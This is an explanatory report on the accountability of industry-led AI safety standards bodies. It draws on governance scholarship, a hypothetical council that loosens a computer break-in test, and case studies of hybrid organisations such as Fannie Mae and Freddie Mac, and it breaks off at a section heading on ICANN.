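# Accountability and oversight of industry-led bodies that set AI safety standards

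## What industry-led AI standards bodies do and what accountability means

An industry-led AI standards body is an organisation that several AI developers govern or mainly fund and that writes shared rules or methods for testing, auditing or securing AI models. The Frontier Model Forum is one example. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on another with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new body is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokers.

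The companies that write these rules are also subject to them. A government agency doing the same work would answer to a minister or a legislature, but it is much less clear who an industry-led body answers to, or whether anyone outside it could make it change its decisions.

### Standards, evaluations, audits and certificates

A standard is a written rule or method that several organisations agree to follow. For example, a hypothetical standard might require a developer to run a model 200 times on a fixed set of computer break-in tasks before releasing it. If the model succeeded more than ten times, the developer would have to hold it back until extra safeguards brought the number down.

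An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and people use the result to judge its risk. Here the evaluation consists of the 200 runs and the final count of successes. A count of 31 is a failure only because the standard sets the limit at 10.

An audit is an outside examination of whether a developer or a model meets the standard. The auditor might rerun the tasks, but could also check that the developer tested the same version it released, that nobody had trained the model on the tasks beforehand, and that the developer reported the count honestly. A certificate is the document a certifier issues if satisfied. It is mainly useful to customers, insurers and governments, who cannot examine the model themselves and want assurance that a developer or model met a specific standard on a specific date.

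It matters what a standard covers. In October 2026, Eswatini's standards authority and a partner firm opened an AI safety centre. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*, the centre will draw on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard with requirements for AI management systems. Such requirements concern how an organisation runs its AI work, so a developer could presumably hold a certificate under the standard even if one of its models failed a break-in test.

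The Eswatini partners also expect that certification will have to wait for validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation, which means that somebody has checked the certifier. *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, has asked for AI testing standards comparable to those in accounting, and for auditors to be certified as well. An organisation that writes a standard and also decides who may audit against it can influence the result through both the standard and the choice of auditors.

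### Why rivals write rules together

The most obvious reason for companies to help set AI safety standards is their expertise. The companies that train the newest models have much of the knowledge about how those models fail, and no company has all of it. Marcussen and Torfing (2003), in *Grasping governance networks*, describe this as normal for governance networks, in which self-governing organisations that depend on one another negotiate over some public purpose. Each organisation gets a seat because it brings something the others can use.

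A shared method also makes results comparable by setting the test conditions. If one developer reports that its model succeeded at 5 per cent of break-in tasks and another reports 12 per cent, comparing the figures is of little use unless both used the same tasks, gave their models the same tools and allowed the same number of tries.

A joint body can also move faster than a legislature. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a call for outside oversight on 12 September 2026. Eleven weeks later, *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, noted that the call had produced no new laws. A common rule also reduces the competitive disadvantage a developer faces when it delays a release for safety testing. OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in a memo, summarised in Elbalad News' *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء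 الاصطناعي* (2026), that shared standards would let progress continue without punishing the more careful firms.

A less flattering explanation is that companies fear regulation. Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the credible prospect that government will legislate or punish if self-regulation fails, and an industry may write its own rules mainly to make that less likely. The recent record of two of the three companies fits this explanation badly. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits, and that government have the power to block the training or release of a model. He wrote that only law would bind everybody. OpenAI's founders asked for shared limits on the same day. But David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large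 developers can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small ones cannot. A company can therefore have selfish reasons to want regulation as well as to avoid it, and its public requests do not reveal which reasons it has. That is one argument for looking at whom a standards body answers to rather than at what its founders intend.

### Bovens's definition

Much European research now uses the definition of accountability that Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can question and judge the actor, who may then face consequences.

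The actor and the forum can each be a person or an organisation. Bovens's examples of forums include a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court and an audit office. (Lower-case "forum" always has Bovens's meaning here and does not refer to the Frontier Model Forum.) The forum need not have appointed the actor or given it its task. A medical tribunal, for example, can discipline a doctor who works for somebody else.

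The duty to explain makes voluntary bodies hard to classify. Bovens accepts duties that are informal or even self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as an example. But he also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, and he excludes actors who are free to give any account they please. A developer that promises to report failed tests but can drop the promise next month probably still has such a duty, as long as breaking the promise would harm it in some way.

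The explanation has to go to a specific forum, so a press release addressed to nobody in particular does not count. The forum must be able to object that the information is inadequate or the conduct was wrong, and then reach a verdict, favourable or not.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences or whether reporting, questioning and judging are enough. Bovens sides with those who think that without possible consequences an actor is merely providing information, though he does not require that the consequences actually occur. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress. Consequences can be formal, such as fines or disciplinary measures, or informal, such as the damage to a career from having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. They can also come from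 outside the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

Bovens defined accountability with public officials in mind, but his definition also applies fairly well to a standards body run by companies, because it describes a relation without specifying who the parties are. Van Osch (2022), in *Accountability in transgovernmental networks*, remarks that it covers a child told to make the bed as easily as a civil servant who awards subsidies.

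Bovens treats the existence of accountability as a yes-or-no question and its quality as a matter of degree. He offers different criteria for judging quality, including how far elected representatives and voters can monitor and correct those who hold power, how well the arrangement deters abuse, and how much it helps an organisation learn from its errors. These criteria can conflict. For example, a closed meeting at which developers frankly discuss their failed tests may be excellent for learning without helping voters monitor them.

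### What accountability is not

Political control is the ability of elected authorities to direct a body's decisions through orders, money and law, often before the body has acted. Accountability concerns past conduct, and Bovens counts it as one of several forms of control. A minister who can veto a draft standard has political control over it, while a parliamentary committee that can summon the drafters afterwards and impose consequences on them is an accountability forum.

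Transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. A developer can publish every test result on its website even if nobody is responsible for reading them or entitled to demand a reply. Consultation lets outsiders influence a rule by commenting on a draft, but it doesn't oblige anyone to justify the rule once it is in force. Oversight, meaning continuing outside monitoring, amounts to accountability only if the monitor can question the body and the answers can have consequences.

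Accountability is most often confused with good conduct. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise when they call an organisation "accountable", from accountability as a mechanism, the arrangement through which a forum can hold it to account. The first sense is popular because it is vague. Bovens cites a count of bills before the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, which found that 50 to 70 in each two-year term had "accountability" in the title and that most of these hardly used the word again. The two senses are separate because a developer can behave well without answering to anyone, while one that behaves badly may have to answer to a court for it. Below, "accountability" refers only to the mechanism.

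### Who answers to whom

A standards body is involved in two accountability relations, which people often confuse. In the first, the developers are the actors and the body is the forum, so the question is whether it can make its members explain their conduct and impose consequences on them. In the second, the body is the actor, and the forum, if there is one, is a regulator, legislature, court or public outside the body.

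This double role is ordinary. Bovens describes how, in a parliamentary democracy, a minister questions officials and in turn answers to parliament, so each person or body between the voter and the lowest official is a forum for those below and an actor to those above. An AI standards body is in the same middle position, except that it may have nobody above it to answer to. It can exist without any government having delegated work to it, so no government is automatically entitled to ask how the work went.

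A standards body can hold its members to account while facing little outside oversight itself, or the reverse. For example, a body could fine its members and expel offenders but meet in private and be outside every regulator's powers. Another might have to give its minutes to a legislature on request but have no power over the developers that belong to it.

There may be some tension between how industry-led standards bodies work and holding them accountable. Marcussen and Torfing argue that members of a governance network keep their agreements more because they trust one another to do so and feel bound by common goals than because they fear legal penalties or exclusion. If AI developers work this way, weak formal penalties do not prove that members ignore the rules. Marcussen and Torfing also hypothesize that members deliberate more openly when shielded from outsiders, and that scrutiny pushes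 them to display fixed positions and bargain. Privacy might then make members candid with one another while keeping everyone else uninformed. They also warn that overly tight outside regulation turns a network into an agency that takes orders.

### A failed test and a loosened one

Suppose five developers have founded a body called the Council, which has adopted the break-in standard with its limit of 10 successes in 200 runs. One member, Arden, tests a new model, counts 31 successes, and releases the model anyway.

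Arden must now explain the failure to the Council if the membership agreement obliges members to report failed tests. Without that duty, the Council may learn of the failure from a newspaper, and anything Arden then posts on its blog is publicity rather than accountability. If the duty exists, the Council's staff or a committee of the other members may ask whether Arden repeated the test with safeguards switched on, who approved the release, and why nobody told the Council beforehand. Committee members may be harsh because they compete with Arden, or lenient because their own next models will face the same test.

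If Arden's answers are poor, the Council can reprimand it, publish a finding, withdraw a certificate or expel it. The effect of these penalties depends on people outside the Council. Losing a certificate matters if hospitals and banks refuse to buy uncertified models, and expulsion matters if membership is worth having. A developer that can resign and keep selling the same model has little to fear from either.

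A year later, three other members have trained models that succeed more than ten times, and the Council raises the limit from ten to forty. It could have a good reason, for instance that many of the old tasks were faulty and counted harmless behaviour as a break-in. Or the members may have wanted to release their models. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right until somebody obtains the Council's reasoning.

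This time the Council is the party that ought to explain. Its members can question it, but they voted for the change, and answering to them is peer accountability at best. A regulator with statutory powers could demand the test data and suspend the new limit. A government testing institute without such powers could still question the Council and report to a minister who has them, which Bovens calls diagonal accountability. Journalists can also ask questions, and bad publicity might follow. If the Council doesn't have to answer any of these parties and faces no consequences for staying silent, no outside accountability relation exists, even if the Council clearly documents the change on its website.

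Even a determined forum would struggle to establish who loosened the test, because a technical committee of members' employees proposed the number, a board approved it, and some of those people have since changed jobs. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can get round it by treating the Council as a single actor and holding it responsible.

Arden's thirty-one successes fall under the new limit of forty, so its model now meets the standard, and the Council can truthfully report that all members comply. Holding members strictly to a standard therefore guarantees little if the body can change the standard without answering to anyone, and compliance figures alone will not show that the standard has changed.

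### What the evidence has to settle

Some political scientists, including Diane Stone, expect mixed public-private networks to escape the control of elected authorities. Most research on such networks concerns settings other than AI, and even there, some claims are more confident than the patchy evidence justifies. Van Osch, writing about networks of national civil servants, found many assertions that accountability was missing, but so little empirical work that it was unclear whether a deficit existed.

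Those civil servants also differ from the people who would staff the Council. According to Van Osch, each civil servant may have to answer to the network, to an administrative superior, and to a political superior who answers to parliament. An engineer whom a developer sends to a standards committee answers to the network and to an employer, which answers to shareholders rather than a minister. This difference could make the problem worse for AI bodies than for the networks that researchers have studied. It could also make those networks a poor guide, so that findings about them overstate or understate the problem in AI bodies. The evidence therefore needs to show which findings about other networks apply to bodies run by a handful of competing AI developers.

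## Theoretical work: why mixed public and private networks may escape political control

Elected politicians can control a ministry through orders, budgets and laws. These tools work less well on a network of officials, companies, consultants and campaigners from several countries, because many of its members work for somebody else. Stone (2008), in *Global Public Policy, Transnational Policy Communities, and Their Networks*, argued that such networks could be hard to control and hold to account.

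### Stone's argument

Stone asks who carries out policy on cross-border problems such as pollution and money laundering. She distinguishes national officials who work with counterparts abroad, the staff of international organisations, and a mixed group of consultants, scientists, business leaders, foundation officers and heads of campaign groups. People in the mixed group are hard to classify as public or private, because governments hire private consultants and appoint private experts to official committees. Some build careers across all three groups. Stone calls members of all three groups "transnational managers" and compares them with traditional bureaucrats.

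Her argument about control takes up one short paragraph. It goes roughly like this:

1. Transnational managers hold offices that are more private, or less public, than those of ordinary bureaucrats. Their organisations therefore tend to behave like companies under regulation rather than like agencies under a legislature.
2. Hybrid organisations, which combine public tasks with private ownership, funding or management, are private and informal and work with delegated authority. This makes them less responsive to what politicians and publics want.
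3. Networks are often temporary, and people can easily take them apart and reassemble them as something else. This makes accountability hard to enforce.
4. Transnational managers are therefore harder to control than bureaucrats, and public authority has become partly private.

Stone concludes cautiously that the managers' hybrid character "suggests that they could be more difficult to control". She is less cautious about responsiveness, which she calls "intrinsically" lower in hybrid organisations. Her paragraph contains no data or citations, although Jonathan Koppell had already examined the control of American hybrid organisations case by case. It makes sense to treat her argument as a set of hypotheses, some stronger than others.

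The point about privatised office seems right for company employees. A minister can promote, transfer or discipline a civil servant, but not an engineer whose salary comes from a company. The point doesn't apply equally to all members of Stone's groups, though, because a national official who attends network meetings still works for a ministry.

Stone's comparison with regulated companies gives a reason to expect politicians to lose control over a network, but it gives a reason to expect weak accountability only where no regulator exists. A finance minister can't normally tell a private bank whom to lend to, but a banking supervisor can inspect the bank, fine it and, in the worst case, close it. Regulated companies are thus hard to direct, but many are highly accountable. An AI standards body without a regulator would face less outside pressure than those companies.

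The claim about responsiveness combines properties that have different effects. A private body has paying members to please. An informal body may have no statute specifying whom it must consult, which leaves courts little to review. But delegation gives politicians some power, because a government can often take back a task it has delegated. If developers set up a body on their own initiative, there is no delegated task to take back. Low responsiveness can also be deliberate. Many legislatures have made central banks independent so that ministers cannot cut interest rates just before an election.

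Temporary networks are hard to hold accountable because a forum needs somebody to question. For example, the members of the Council, the invented body that raised the limit on a computer break-in test from 10 successes to 40, might dissolve it a month later and found a new body with the same staff. If a parliamentary committee summoned the new body, its staff could truthfully answer that the new body had never changed a limit. The committee could still question the developers, which have not dissolved, so this tactic works best against a forum whose powers extend only to the body.

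### How Stone's later work treats the argument

Stone and Ladi (2015), in *Global public policy and transnational administration*, mention "fraying accountability" as a concern and urge colleagues to study administrators who are not public servants. Their running example is the Global Gas Flaring Reduction partnership, launched in 2002, through which governments and oil companies try to reduce the burning of unwanted gas at oil fields. The World Bank hosts its secretariat, and signatories such as BP, Chevron and ExxonMobil work towards a voluntary standard for their own industry.

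The partnership resembles an AI standards body in one respect, since the companies whose conduct the standard addresses are among the partners. But Stone and Ladi present the case as an illustration. They do not compare the partnership with a government agency or ask whether any legislature tried and failed to direct it. They observe that most of the world's public pays little attention to gas flaring because it is so technical and happens in so few places. This observation probably applies to AI testing too.

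In *Global Governance De-Politicised*, Stone (2017) gives politicians a larger role in the loss of political control. She discusses depoliticisation as the passing of responsibility and accountability away from government. A minister who hands a difficult problem to a partnership can then describe it as beyond national control. If so, politicians have chosen to give up control, and stronger parliamentary powers will achieve little while members prefer not to use them. The need for expertise also makes public scrutiny harder. Stone's example is the international framework on bank capital, which takes so much effort to understand that few citizens can question it.

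In *Making Global Policy* (2019), a short book on the whole field, Stone claims more firmly than in 2008 that there is a "hiatus" of political control over bureaucracies in global policy-making. Legislatures and parties can usually control a national bureaucracy, and watchdogs and citizens' movements can monitor it from below, but transnational administrators are further from both kinds of oversight. Yet Stone asks whether these administrators actually behave differently as a result, and notes that whether they face similar constraints has received "scant academic attention". She also insists that states remain powerful and that their sovereignty still constrains the new actors.

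*Making Global Policy* also casts doubt on the premise that these networks are temporary. The World Commission on Dams, which existed from 1998 to 2001, had an end date in its constitution, but Stone calls such clauses unusual. Most partnerships between governments and private actors try to grow and become permanent, and the agricultural research partnership CGIAR has existed since 1971. A forum can summon a permanent body with a secretariat more easily than a loose group that meets twice and disperses. The premise holds mainly in the weaker form that members could dissolve or replace a network, which may be enough to make a forum careful about pressing them.

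### Which networks the argument covers

The word "network" covers very different arrangements. Stone sorts them in *Making Global Policy* by who takes part and why anyone defers to them.

| Type of network | Who takes part | Source of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transnational advocacy network | Campaign groups and activists | Moral persuasion | International Campaign to Ban Landmines |
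| Trans-governmental network | National officials and regulators | The members' public offices | Basel Committee on Banking Supervision |
| Knowledge network | Scientists, think tanks, professional bodies | Expertise | Research networks that advise governments |
| Transnational private regulation | Companies and other private actors that set standards | Coordination of a market | Forest Stewardship Council |
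| Transnational public–private partnership | Governments, international organisations, companies, civil society | Pooled resources and bargaining | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

A body governed only by AI developers is a form of transnational private regulation, which Stone explicitly sets aside. She is describing an emerging global public sector, and private regulators lack the formal government funding and official participation that would make them part of it. She had made the same distinction in 2008, when she contrasted "semi-private" networks such as Gavi with private regimes such as credit-rating agencies and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Her 2017 chapter gives ISO as an example of a "unilateral" private initiative. Stone and Ladi adopt a classification by the legal scholars Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart that also separates mixed bodies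 from private ones. In it, private and governmental actors jointly run the Codex Alimentarius Committee on food safety, while ISO counts as administration by a private institution.

Stone's argument was not about developer-only bodies, and only parts of it apply to them. Their offices are even more private than those she had in mind, but these bodies never held public authority that could be semi-privatised. The argument starts to apply once a government relies on such a body, for instance by writing its test limits into law or by buying only models that carry its certificate. Stone notes that private regulators often work with some government recognition, so a body can reach this point without changing its board or its rules. A legislature that wanted to attach conditions would do best to do so when the government begins to rely on the body.

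Stone mentions that governments may let companies write such rules because they consider a field too technical for officials or fail to agree among themselves. Private rule-makers can then win acceptance because of their expertise and economic strength. International accounting rules are one of her examples. AI testing seems to meet both conditions, which makes an industry-led body likely but does not ensure that it will be accountable.

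Thomas Biersteker uses the term "transnational policy network" more narrowly in *The Role of Transnational Policy Networks in Contemporary Global Governance* (Global Challenges, 2020). He means a group of individuals in public and private institutions who share an expertise, a technical language and broad normative concerns, but who need not agree on what policy should be. People need to know that language to join. Members matter most when a policy is being developed or needs reform, and are less concerned with running regulatory schemes. Most are not paid directly for taking part.

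A developer-only standards body also falls outside this class, because its members are companies, its business is writing rules, and its committees presumably consist of people whose employers pay them to attend. But the individuals who design AI tests at developers, universities and government institutes could well form a network in Biersteker's sense, and the body could be one of the places where they meet. A test limit might then begin as a suggestion among specialists and reach the body's committee later, when nobody remembers who proposed it. No forum can summon an informal network of this kind, but it also includes people who don't work for developers and who know enough to object.

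Biersteker accepts that critics are right to worry about experts who set priorities for international organisations without being fully accountable. He replies that the networks have in many cases reinforced existing institutions, and cites their role in targeted sanctions and in codes of conduct for private military companies. These examples suggest that the networks were useful, but they provide little evidence about whom the experts answered to, since a group can be useful for a long time without being accountable.

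### Papadopoulos on how accountability fails

Stone says little about how political control is lost. Yannis Papadopoulos (2007) describes more of the steps in *Problems of Democratic Accountability in Network and Multilevel Governance*. He examines policy that officials, experts and interest groups make together, often across local, national and European levels of government.

One of his reasons is that voters see little of what a network does. Much of the bargaining is informal, and many voters don't know that the network exists, so they cannot punish a politician for concessions made in it.

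Networks also become detached from the institutions of representative democracy. A parliament may formally keep the final decision, but it receives a compromise that the interested parties have already negotiated. If it amends one clause, a party may withdraw its consent to the others. Members of parliament who want any result therefore tend to approve the whole compromise.

When several levels of government take part, each can blame another. For example, a national minister might say that Brussels insisted, while a European official might say that the national governments agreed. Each parliament can question only its own participants, so it gets only a partial account.

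Papadopoulos also objects that networks include few elected representatives and ordinary citizens compared with administrators, experts and organised interests. The head of a trade association may answer quite strictly to its members, but other people affected by the policy can't remove her.

His last concern is that accountability to peers replaces accountability to the public. Members of a network watch each other closely because they need partners who keep their promises. This can produce strong discipline, but that discipline holds members to whatever they have agreed, so a delegate who honours a bargain that is bad for outsiders will gain colleagues' trust.

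Some of these mechanisms fit a developer-only body better than others. Low visibility and peer accountability can occur without government participation, and the composition problem is more severe when every member comes from the same industry. Detachment from parliament does not apply at first, because a private body was never attached to one, but it could arise if a legislature decided to adopt the body's standard. Legislators would then receive a long technical document that few of them could amend without help from the people who wrote it.

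These are all tendencies, and some have obvious remedies. For example, a network can publish its minutes, and a parliament can ask for a draft before the parties have reached agreement. Papadopoulos's argument implies that networks will often fail to take such steps, but reasoning alone cannot establish this empirical claim.

### Two defences of networks

Anne-Marie Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) is the best-known defence of networks made up of public officials. As Stone summarises it, Slaughter thinks the state is splitting into its parts rather than disappearing. Regulators, judges and legislators link up with their counterparts abroad, and their authority comes from the formal offices they hold at home. Slaughter therefore sees these networks as a system of checks and balances that keeps officials accountable and responsive.

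Regulators who agree to international standards are held to account at home only if someone there questions them. An insurance supervisor may have to defend such a standard before a national parliament, or may never be asked about it. Tests on trans-governmental networks can help to show which happens. Even if they show that parliaments do ask, this kind of accountability does not reach a body made up only of developers, because an engineer whom a company sends to a committee holds no public office. If a government regulator had a seat on the committee, its parliament could ask how the regulator had voted, but not how the companies had.

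In *Multisectoral Networks in Global Governance* (2004), Thorsten Benner, Wolfgang Reinicke and Jan Martin Witte defend mixed networks, in which governments, companies and civil society all take part. They concede that the two most familiar kinds of accountability don't apply to such networks, because no electorate votes for them and no clear superior gives them orders. They propose combining several other pressures, so that participants answer to their professional peers, to the public through their reputations, to customers and investors, to donors, and to a small extent to courts.

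They consider reputation the most important of these. Companies with valuable brands, governments and charities all lose something when a campaign group names and shames them. Companies that care nothing for their reputation would escape this pressure, but Benner and colleagues think such companies are unlikely to join a network. That is weak reassurance, because if an AI developer is indifferent to criticism and stays out of every joint body, its absence protects the reputation of those bodies without making anyone safer.

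The proposal has demanding conditions. The network and each participant must disclose how they select members, make decisions and spend money. Power must be spread out enough for participants to check each other. Benner and colleagues warn twice against collusion and think that some competition between participants is healthy. In their networks, a campaign group has reason to expose a company, and a government has reason to check both. Five AI developers compete for customers, but they may all want the same lenient test limit. The theory of plural accountability was designed for networks with both public and private members, and its conditions suggest that it will work worst where all the members come from one industry.

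Benner and colleagues also argue that critics unfairly measure networks against an ideal democracy that no country has achieved. They would instead compare networks with existing international institutions, which are often closed clubs of governments. This objection has some force for AI. If the realistic alternative to a joint standard is that every developer writes its own, even a poorly supervised joint body might make the rules easier for outsiders to compare. But the body looks much worse if the alternative is a statutory regulator. People who agree about how the body works can therefore disagree about whether it is an improvement, because they expect different things to happen without it.

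In 2004, neither the critics nor the defenders of these networks had much data. Benner and colleagues acknowledge that the empirical basis is "still very weak" and largely impressionistic, and that the available studies favour successful networks and seldom look at accountability. They were hardly neutral, since all three had helped to write *Critical Choices* (2000), a book for the United Nations that Stone counts as early advocacy for partnerships.

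### Seven mechanisms, and whether they add up

Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) give a longer list in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*. Benner and colleagues had drawn on an earlier draft by Keohane, and their five mechanisms all reappear, joined by hierarchical and supervisory accountability. The Council can serve as the example for each:

- **Hierarchical:** superiors hold subordinates to account. The Council's director dismisses a manager who concealed faulty test data.
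- **Supervisory:** one organisation oversees another. A regulator that has officially recognised the Council's standard demands reasons for the new limit and threatens to withdraw recognition.
- **Fiscal:** funders ask what became of their money. A foundation that paid for the break-in tasks withholds its next grant until the Council explains why it discarded half of them.
- **Legal:** courts require people to obey the law and justify their conduct. A hospital that suffered a break-in sues, and a judge orders the Council to hand over its minutes.
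- **Market:** customers and investors take their business elsewhere. Banks stop accepting the Council's certificate after the limit rises to 40.
- **Peer:** comparable organisations judge each other. Government testing institutes decline to treat the Council's results as equivalent to their own.
- **Public reputational:** bad publicity has a cost. Newspapers report the change, and several good engineers turn down jobs at the Council.

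Grant and Keohane also distinguish two answers to the question of who is entitled to hold power to account. The first is those who entrusted the power, and the second is those affected by its use. The Council looks perfectly accountable on the first view, because its members gave it its task and can replace its board. On the second view it may be hardly accountable at all, since the hospital's patients have no say. Disputes about industry-led bodies often depend on who each side thinks is entitled to hold them to account, and evidence about procedures won't resolve these disputes if the sides disagree on that.

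Having many forums also creates conflicts among them. *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (Black, 2008) examines regulation shared among many bodies, some of them private. Different groups judge a regulator by different standards, such as legality, fairness, effectiveness and democratic representation, and satisfying one group can mean losing the approval of another. Security agencies might insist that the Council keep its break-in tasks secret, while academics insist that it publish them so that others can check the results. Somebody will call the Council unaccountable whichever it chooses, so complaints alone don't prove an accountability deficit.

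Black adds that regulators can shape these demands and cultivate the audiences they find easiest to satisfy. The Council, for example, could answer the security agencies promptly and at length, then cite their approval when academics complain.

Several weak mechanisms can add up to a fairly strong one. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of five mechanisms has a 20 per cent chance of making the Council answer for an unjustified change to a test. If the mechanisms work independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, so at least one will succeed about 67 per cent of the time.

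But the mechanisms may not be independent. Banks, journalists, donors, courts and peers all need to know that the change was unjustified, and they may all depend on the same disclosure. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the Council's reasoning becomes known, and that each mechanism then works two times out of three. Each mechanism alone still has a 20 per cent chance of working. Together, however, they succeed just under 30 per cent of the time, because none of them can work in the 70 per cent of cases where the reasoning stays hidden. Adding more forums would barely help. Giving a single forum the power to demand documents would help more.

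Accountability mechanisms can also work against each other. The simple calculation assumes that every forum would punish an unjustified loosening of the test, but customers may want new models quickly and investors may want the revenue. Market accountability would then reward the Council for raising the limit, and that reward might outweigh the bad publicity.

More hopefully, weak forums might divide the work, so that no single forum has to do everything that Bovens's definition requires. A journalist might reveal the new limit, a university group might rerun the tests, and a legislative committee might then threaten the Council with regulation. But every step has to succeed. If each has an independent 50% chance, all three succeed one time in eight. Weak forums seem likely to provide effective accountability together only where at least one of them can obtain information that the members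 would rather keep private, and where the others mostly want the same outcome. A developer-only body doesn't guarantee either condition.

### The shadow of hierarchy

*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert, 2008) examines how the threat of legislation leads companies to regulate themselves, using the European plastics and paper industries as cases. Government also has reason to accept self-regulation, which saves it the effort of legislating and lets it use the industry's knowledge.

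A simple version of the companies' calculation shows what the threat has to look like. Let *L* be the cost to the industry of a law, *p* the probability of that law if the industry does nothing, and *q* the probability if the industry regulates itself at cost *S*. Self-regulation pays when

*S* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

If the law would cost companies 100, and self-regulation reduces its probability from 60 to 20 per cent, they should be willing to spend up to 40 on self-regulation. If legislators are unlikely to act anyway, and self-regulation reduces the probability only from 10 to 5 per cent, companies should spend at most 5. The incentive also vanishes if legislators are certain to act whatever the industry does, because self-regulation then leaves the probability unchanged. A threat of legislation is therefore useful only if it is both credible and conditional, so that companies expect a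 law if they do badly and expect to avoid it if they do well.

Even under a strong threat of legislation, each company would prefer to leave the work of preventing it to the others, because a law would apply to the whole industry. A few large developers can probably solve this free-rider problem more easily than hundreds of small firms, because each can see whether the others contribute. But a developer that doesn't join them still benefits if no law is passed.

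The formula also shows how companies might cheat. The benefit to them is a lower probability of legislation, which depends on what legislators believe. If legislators can't tell a strict test from a lenient one, a well-presented lenient test lowers the probability just as much and costs less. The shadow of hierarchy is therefore a poor substitute for accountability. A government can make its threat depend on what the body does only if it has someone who can question the body and understand the answers. This will be hardest for governments that rely on industry because they lack technical staff.

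The theory also assumes that companies want to avoid legislation. This holds for many industries, but perhaps not for Anthropic, whose chief executive has asked for binding rules. For a developer that expects to gain from a law, *L* is negative, and the prospect of that law gives it no reason to pay for self-regulation. A legislature could put pressure on such a company only by threatening a different law from the one the company had asked for.

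## Case studies of hybrid organisations and self-regulators

Private organisations have done public work in the United States for decades, so researchers can compare Stone's hypotheses with what happened to some of them. Two mortgage companies, the corporation that coordinates internet names, the brokers' self-regulator and a nuclear safety institute are particularly useful comparisons for AI. All five are American in origin and only the internet corporation works mainly across borders, so they provide better evidence about hybrid and private status than about transnational policy.

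### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Congress created Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to help finance American homes. They buy mortgages from lenders, who can then make new loans with the money. They were also profit-seeking companies with private shareholders, which made them hybrids. In *The Politics of Quasi-Government* (2003), Jonathan Koppell attributes the appeal of hybrids to a belief that they combine public accountability with private efficiency. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, an expert from the government's audit office told Congress that people generally believed a government corporation would make airport screening more accountable, and would be less bureaucratic than a federal agency.

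Koppell tested the narrower question of whether politicians could get hybrids to do what they wanted. He compared hybrids with ordinary agencies in housing, export promotion and international market development. In housing, he looked at a large federal department, a government corporation and three government-sponsored enterprises (companies like Fannie Mae). Because the organisations in each area had similar tasks and dealt with similar interest groups, structure was a plausible explanation if, for example, a mortgage company ignored Congress more often than the housing department did.

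Koppell held that a principal, his term for a politician entitled to direct an organisation, had control to the extent that the organisation satisfied the principal's preferences. This measure is better than counting legal powers, because a committee may never use the powers it has. But if Congress wants more mortgages for people on low incomes, and Fannie Mae provides them because they are profitable, the measure would count this as control even though Congress did not cause it.

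Koppell found that hybrids were on average less likely than agencies to satisfy their principals, but that much depended on what the principals wanted. He points out that a president may be able to make the Environmental Protection Agency enforce its rules more strictly but not less strictly. A legislature might likewise find it easy to get an AI standards body to add a new test, but very hard to get it to adopt a limit that would delay a member's best model. The body's compliance with an easy request would therefore be weak evidence that it would comply with a harder one.

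One reason for the difference between hybrids and agencies is that Congress can cut a department's annual budget, but government-sponsored enterprises are outside the federal budget. Koppell describes Congress as relying instead on indirect influence through the enterprises' regulators. He also argues that to control any organisation, Congress needs timely performance data, regular opportunities for review, unlimited access to information and the power to rewrite the relevant law. The structure of hybrids makes Congress's usual tools less effective at securing these.

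He found no sign that anyone intended this loss of control. Stone's later work, by contrast, describes politicians who hand over difficult problems and then deny responsibility for them. Both accounts may be right about different organisations, but the remedies differ, because a legislature that lost control by accident may be glad to have it back.

Congress could still change the law, and in 1992 it overhauled the regulation of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Koppell (2001), in *Hybrid Organizations and the Alignment of Interests*, reconstructs how this happened. He concludes that hybrid status gave the companies political resources that neither agencies nor ordinary companies have, and that they could manipulate how interest groups lined up around them. As private companies with a public mission, they could spend profits on lobbying and also warn politicians that a new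 rule would hurt home buyers. Koppell had worked for their regulator from 1993 to 1995, so he wasn't a detached observer.

According to Stanton (2009), in *Government-Sponsored Enterprises*, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac successfully resisted bank-type regulation and capital requirements, while many lawmakers neglected warnings from academics and practitioners. *Lessons from Public Administration* adds that the companies chose their chief officers largely for skill at managing political risk rather than at running very large financial institutions. Congress created a stronger regulator in July 2008, and the government took control of both companies that September. Ordinary banks also failed that year, so hybrid status alone does not explain the collapse. The case better supports a narrower claim, that an organisation with enough money and political allies can delay stronger oversight for a long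 time.

Koppell considers hybrids unsuitable for some tasks but did not conclude that governments should give them up altogether. In a 2004 review of *The Politics of Quasi-Government*, Robert Stoker summarises Koppell's view that hybrids are harder to control but not "inimical to democracy".

An AI standards body would share several features that made Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hard to control. Legislators could not cut its budget, its staff would know more about testing than any legislative committee, and very rich companies could lobby on its behalf. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had charters from Congress and a regulator with a duty to supervise them, while a standards body founded by AI developers could operate without either.

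### ICANN and five meanings of accountability

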